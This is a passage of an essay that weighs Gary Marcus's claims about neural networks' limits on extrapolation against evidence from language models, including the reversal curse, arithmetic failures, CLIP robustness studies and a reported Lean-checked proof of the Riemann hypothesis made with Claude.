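Lake and Baroni had suggested this remedy in 2017, and in 2023 they reported in *Nature* on a network trained that way. Its training consisted of many small tasks in which the meanings of words changed, so it had to infer each meaning from a few examples and use the word in new combinations. It solved the "jump" test with more than 99 per cent accuracy without a separate symbolic component. The result favours Bengio on whether a network can learn to combine a new word systematically. But the network acquired this ability by training on that kind of generalisation, and it still failed on the longer sequences, which required a kind it had not been trained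 on.

### Marcus's hybrid systems

Two months after the debate, Marcus set out his alternative in *The Next Decade in AI* (2020). He called for systems that combine learning with symbol manipulation, have a large store of abstract and causal knowledge, reason with that knowledge, and maintain internal models of the situation they are dealing with. Only the first requirement follows at all directly from his argument about extrapolation.

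Marcus uses "symbol manipulation" to mean the machinery of ordinary computer programs: variables, instances (their particular values), bindings between the two, and operations over variables. He contrasts its reliability with that of a network that had learned to add 1s correctly up to a total of 6 but failed from 7 onwards. He accepts that operations over variables don't explain how to learn, so he wants to combine them with deep learning or a successor.

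His examples of successful hybrids include AlphaGo, which used deep networks to evaluate Go positions and a symbolic search tree to explore moves. Another is OpenAI's robot hand that solved a Rubik's Cube, in which a network controlled the fingers and a conventional algorithm worked out the solution. *A Smoldering Conflict Flares* records the objection that the robot could have learned that part too with more training. Such examples show that hybrids can work well, but not that a network could never learn to do the symbolic part itself.

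### What they disagreed about

The public exchange soon turned to the definition of deep learning. *The Best Way Forward For AI*, the organisers' page for the debate, lists five replies within ten days. Marcus called the first part of his post-mortem "The Deep Learning Pivot". Bengio answered the same day and, after another reply from Marcus, gave his definition.

In 2018 Marcus described deep learning, as it was mainly used, as a statistical technique for classifying patterns with many-layered networks. A network that reasons step by step about named objects is a change of direction by that description, but Bengio saw it as a further development of deep learning. In *Deep Learning for System 2 Processing*, Bengio (2020) says that some built-in assumptions are always necessary and that deep learning already has several, but he prefers simple ones that apply widely.

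The word "symbol" caused similar confusion. Marcus uses it so broadly that it covers an output unit standing for a word, and by that definition every current system has symbols. In his slides, Bengio rejects "rule-based symbol-manipulation" because it has difficulties with large-scale learning, uncertainty and efficient search, and because its symbols lack a basis in perception. These are objections to classical AI, and Marcus shared some of them. Bengio still wanted networks to manipulate "variables, instances, references & indirection", which is close to Marcus's list. In *Neurosymbolic AI*, d'Avila Garcez and Lamb (2020) make a related complaint that Hinton tends to use "symbolic AI" for hand-built systems that cannot learn.

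That overlap also makes the word "hybrid" ambiguous. Marcus welcomed Bengio's interest in passing variables by name as a sign that the dispute was easing, because this is a standard symbolic technique. Bengio saw it as part of deep learning. Marcus would decide such cases by examining whether a network's components correspond to variables, bindings and operations, whatever its designers call them. He would count a successful network with such components as a victory for both symbol manipulation and neural networks, and would concede if a network succeeded without any of them. This is a clearer commitment than he made in 2001, though he gives no rule for deciding when a correspondence is close enough.

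Marcus and Bengio still disagreed about how a system should get these operations and how exact they need to be. Marcus was sympathetic to Bengio's work on causes and modules but doubted that it would be enough. He guessed that causal learning would need some innate constraint on how a system represents causes, and that this would probably lead to a hybrid. In a reply that Marcus quotes, Bengio bet that deep learning could achieve "symbolic-like computation" on a very different basis, with human limitations such as handling only a few levels of recursion. Marcus bet that any robust system would have some mechanism for binding variables and operating on them. Both could be right if a network learned such a mechanism from examples. Their positions conflict over whether a network could reason about as well as a person without identifiable variables, and over tasks that require the same exact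 operation on inputs of any length.

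## Large language models: unfamiliar cases, scale and pretraining

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word, from the tokens before it. Its pretraining covers much of the public web. Marcus argues that these models have the limit he described in 1998 and 2001, because they too lack explicit variables and operations over them. He says that training examples can never cover every possible case, and that a system without such operations is "out of luck" on cases outside those examples. In 2023 he cited two examples with numerical results: facts that models could recall in only one direction, and long multiplication.

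### Facts learned in one direction

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 (trained it further) on invented facts such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*". The largest model could supply the name from the description 96.7 per cent of the time if the description had come first in training, but never if the name had come first. In the second case, it gave the right name no higher probability than a random one. Larger models, paraphrases and more examples didn't help.

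They also tested GPT-4 on real facts. It could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but when they asked for the child of each parent it had named, it answered correctly for only 33 per cent, even with ten tries at each question. They treated the second result as tentative because they did not know what was in GPT-4's training data.

Marcus saw this as the same failure he had found with identity in 1998, and it does recall his complaint that Hinton's family-tree network could not infer that siblings are siblings of each other. But the invented facts used ordinary words, so the reversed questions were inside the training space and the 1998 derivation does not predict the failure. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) provides a closer link. It reports that models learn to answer in reverse only if training requires them to predict the first-named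 entity, much as Marcus's tenth output unit could learn to switch on only if its target was sometimes 1. Even then, the models seemed to store the two directions as separate entries.

Berglund and colleagues report that models easily reverse a fact given in the prompt, even one with invented names, which is awkward for Marcus. A search tool that fetches the right page should therefore avoid the problem. Marcus calls reversal within the prompt template matching and objects that the abstraction does not carry over from one context to another. That is a fair complaint about learning, but a model that can reverse any fact in its prompt does not lack the operation altogether. It fails to apply the operation to facts stored in its weights.

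The gap between direct and reversed questions about real facts is now much smaller. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models without tools on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. GPT-5 answered 82.9 per cent of direct questions and 74 per cent of reversed ones about facts it could complete in their original context. Letting it reason before answering cut the gap from 9 points to 2. On multiple-choice questions, the reversed form was no harder than the direct one. But many of these facts probably appear on the web in both orders, so the improvement may be partly due to wider coverage in the training data.

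The failure persists with invented facts, which remove that doubt. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on fictional celebrities. It could not name them from their descriptions even in 16 attempts. After further training in how to reason from memory, it sometimes succeeded by listing the names it remembered, recalling the description that went with each, and stopping at a match. Each check runs in the direction the model was trained on, so this method works around the reversal. The model still did far worse than when the facts were in the prompt.

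### Long multiplication

Marcus's second example, in *Math is hard* (2023), was MathGLM, a model with 2 billion parameters trained on 50 million arithmetic records. He cited a paper reporting that MathGLM got 85 per cent of five-digit multiplications right, compared with about 5 per cent for ChatGPT and 100 per cent for a pocket calculator. MathGLM's accuracy fell as the numbers grew. Marcus concluded that the model generalised by similarity to its training examples and never learned the algorithm, however much data it had.

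Results since then depend heavily on whether a model can write out its working. According to *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), most models solve over 90 per cent of three-digit multiplications without written reasoning, but even frontier models cannot solve five-digit ones. In *LLM Mental Math*, an informal test, sanand0 gave 67 models seven multiplications, five times each. By June 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 had answered all of them correctly, up to nine digits by nine. But seven problems is a small sample, and the largest, 987,654,321 × 123,456,789, is a well-known example whose answer is easy to find online.

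Small models still do badly. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, tested five of them on 16,991 problems of up to three digits by four, and accuracy ranged from 25 to 61 per cent. The wrong answers of one model, Qwen3.5-2B, were off by only 1.1 per cent on average. When it got the tens digit wrong, the digit still had the correct parity 93 per cent of the time, compared with about 44 per cent by chance. Neither a table of remembered answers nor a calculator would fail this way. The model seems to compute several partial facts about the answer and combine them imperfectly.

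Experiments with multiplication also bear on Marcus's claim that such models never find the algorithm. UChicago News' *Why can't powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?* describes transformers with 2 to 12 layers that all scored below 1 per cent on four-digit multiplication after standard training. Dataconomy's *Standard AI models fail simple math without specialized training* (2025) reports that a two-layer model reached 99 per cent with a different training method. That model computed products of digit pairs in its early layers and stored them for later use. The results illustrate the distinction Marcus drew in 1998 between what a network can represent and what it will learn from examples. They support his claim for standard training, but show that changing the training can be enough, without adding a symbolic component.

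Errors in long addition suggest that models have something like the procedure but execute it unreliably, which is a different fault from having no procedure beyond the training examples. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked models from 2024 and 2025 to add pairs of numbers with up to 100 digits, and accuracy fell with length for every model that worked without tools. In most errors, the model either lined the numbers up wrongly or slipped on a carry where a column added up to 9 or 10. The carrying slips looked like independent accidents. If a model slips on 1 per cent of such columns, it will avoid these slips in about 82 per cent of sums with 20 of them (0.99²⁰). A model that runs a short program instead, which Marcus would count as a hybrid, makes few errors, mostly when it fails to use the program or miscopies the result.

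### Does the 1998 derivation cover transformers?

Marcus derived training independence for networks in which every input and output unit has its own weights. Nearly all large language models are transformers, which instead apply the same weights at every position in the text. If a transformer reads binary numbers one digit at a time, it uses the same output unit for "1" at the end of a number as at the beginning, so training on even numbers does teach that unit to switch on.

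New words rarely bring new feature values either. A model splits an unfamiliar word such as "blicket" into pieces that appeared many times in other words during training. It can then copy these pieces using attention components called induction heads. When the current token has occurred earlier in the text, an induction head finds the token that followed it then and makes that token more likely to come next. After "a blicket is a", for example, it finds the first "a" and makes the first piece of "blicket" more likely. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) describes this copying as largely independent of content, which is close to what Marcus required of an operation over variables.

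Part of the derivation still applies to the output layer, where each token in the vocabulary has its own weights. If a token is never the right answer in training, every example pushes its score down. In 2023 Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins found tokens, one of them a Reddit username, that GPT-3 could not repeat when asked, probably because these strings were in the vocabulary but hardly ever appeared in the training text. This is the copying failure Marcus described, but it affects only a handful of unusual strings.

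Marcus's point that the same examples can fit more than one rule also applies to transformers. If a transformer is trained only on even binary numbers, its examples fit both "copy each digit" and "copy each digit and end with 0". Shared weights allow it to learn the first rule, which is the one people infer. They don't guarantee that it will, because it also has the position information it would need to learn the second.

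Marcus could say that a transformer that copies arbitrary tokens implements variables by his 1998 criterion, with the position as the variable, the token as its value and copying as the operation. Griffiths and colleagues themselves liken attention to memory addressing in symbolic computing. But if Marcus counts induction heads, which do this kind of copying, as symbol manipulation, he can no longer explain language models' failures by saying that the models have no operations over variables. He would have to say that they have too few such operations or use them unreliably, and his 1998 derivation gives no reason to expect either.

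### Two replies from scale and pretraining

Defenders of neural networks often answer Marcus by pointing to the size and breadth of modern training. McClelland and Plaut made an early version of this reply when they appealed to what infants had heard before the experiment. Defenders may mean that broad data makes once unfamiliar inputs familiar, in which case they accept Marcus's premise that networks do badly far from their examples. They may instead reject that premise and mean that broad training produces abstractions that carry over to inputs that are still unfamiliar.

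Much of the research meant to distinguish the two versions of the reply concerns CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match images with captions. CLIP recognises objects in sketches and other unusual pictures far better than earlier classifiers trained on ImageNet. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training* (2022), Fang and colleagues tested five possible causes, including the amount of data and the use of captions. They found that the diversity of the training images explained most of the advantage, as we would expect under either version of the reply.

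In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023), Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed training images that closely resembled the test images, until the rest were no closer to the test images than ImageNet's photographs are, and trained CLIP again. Accuracy fell on some tests but stayed high overall, so close matches could not fully explain CLIP's performance. For *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), they removed entire styles of picture. Models trained only on natural photographs did much worse on drawings and other renditions, which suggests that much of CLIP's success depends on having those styles in its training data.

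The cleanest way to control what a language model has seen is to train it from scratch. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* did this with letter strings, and accuracy fell from almost perfect to almost zero when the test required transformations, or combinations of them, that were not in the training data. An obvious objection is that these were small models trained on only one artificial task, so their failure is little evidence about whether broad training produces abstractions, as it is supposed to.

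The same objection applies to *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities* (Bhatia, 2026), but its example is unusually clear. Bhatia trained a small transformer on a million solutions to the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles into order. It solved 99.9 per cent of randomly scrambled boards, but failed on a board one move from the solution, and gave its wrong moves a probability of over 97 per cent. Only two of the more than ten trillion possible boards are one move from the solution, so the million random starting boards in training almost certainly included neither. Yet each tile had started in its proper place in tens of thousands of examples, which puts the easy board inside Marcus's training space. The training data also contained the final move a million times, always at the end of a longer solution. The result is good evidence for Marcus's later claim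 about outliers, but is not evidence for or against his 1998 claim.

Chaudhry and colleagues avoid the objection about small models, because they added invented facts to a model that already had broad pretraining. They compared two remedies on two separate sets of facts. The first was to widen coverage by adding training statements that spelled out what followed from the facts. This helped with the set they had expanded but not with the other. The second was to train the model to reason from memory about one set, and this helped about as much with the other set, which it had not practiced reasoning about. The model had learned a way of using its knowledge that carried over to new facts, as the second version of the reply predicts. The benefit was large for questions that it could answer by chaining facts together, such as "dogs are mammals, mammals are warm-blooded", and small for pure reversals.

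Some gaps in coverage are also hard to close with more data. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, point out that the reversal problem persists even after training on trillions of tokens, because most facts are rare. They got better results by training on each text backwards as well as forwards. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, changed the training data instead and raised a small pretrained model's score on reversed facts from near zero to 50 per cent. *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (2025) traces the failure to how transformers bind concepts together, a diagnosis close to Marcus's, and reports some success with a different network design. In all three cases, people first identified the missing regularity and then designed a remedy for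 it.

### Signs of symbols

Griffiths and colleagues return to the argument's original subject, the human mind. Cognitive scientists have long cited three abilities as evidence that people think by manipulating symbols: combining known parts in new ways, producing endless new structures, and learning rules from few examples. Modern networks now show all three to a considerable degree. About 67 per cent of the sentences GPT-2 generated had a syntactic structure not found in its training data. These abilities are therefore no longer good evidence that the mind works by manipulating symbols.

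This removes a premise from Marcus's case against eliminative connectionism but does not settle whether his conclusion is right. He always allowed that networks could generalise to new structures made of familiar words. Griffiths and colleagues also accept that networks might get these abilities by implementing symbolic systems. They add that networks acquire the abilities only after training on the products of such systems, including language, mathematics and computer code. They also note that the circuits researchers have found inside models often fail when the input changes slightly.

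### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers and had been unsolved since 1859. The proof is about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically, and the Lean community confirmed it the next day, as Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*.

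Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but doubted that it would generalise. An exceptional mathematician had guided Claude for months. The work also relied on Lean, a symbolic program, and its library mathlib, which contains over two million lines of formal mathematics that many people had built over years. Fields such as biology and business have nothing comparable, and few of their answers can be checked as exactly. He compared the proof to Deep Blue's 1997 chess victory over Garry Kasparov, which led to little outside chess.

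The point about guidance is the weakest of these. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement in which Alpöge says that he steered the work to the right setting, by analogy with a simpler case, and that Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line". New mathematics also doesn't always need that much guidance. OpenAI released 377 results in October, and Torres, summarising a report in *Quanta Magazine*, writes that most of them came from a single prompt. The point about Lean is stronger, since a network working with a proof checker is a hybrid of the kind Marcus has long recommended. But a checker mainly rejects faulty steps, so the ideas still had to come from Claude or Alpöge.

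Whether the proof is evidence of extrapolation depends on how the word is defined. Under the 1998 definition it is not evidence either way, because a proof can be entirely new and still use only symbols that occurred in training. The geometric definition is no more useful, since almost any new text of this length would lie outside the hull of the training data. In the statistical sense, the proof was certainly improbable, as mathematicians had failed to produce one for more than 150 years. But any long text is improbable as a whole, and each step of this one may have resembled something in the literature. According to Torres, the number theorist Filippo Nuccio said the argument drew on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

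The proof of the Riemann hypothesis matters most for Marcus's looser claim about outliers. In 2024 he listed "high-level reasoning in unusual circumstances" among the things that machine learning struggles with because of outliers. If the proof was very different from the training examples, a system built around a neural network has now produced a result far outside them. If it was similar to them because it recombined known methods, then systems can solve some of the hardest known problems while staying close to their training examples, and the limit is much less restrictive than his examples suggest.

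The proof shows that a model can sometimes solve a very unusual problem, but not how often it would succeed on unusual cases where nothing catches its mistakes. That rate matters for a driver-assistance system that meets an overturned trailer, because it has to be right the first time, while a mathematician with a proof checker can discard any number of failed attempts and keep the one that works.
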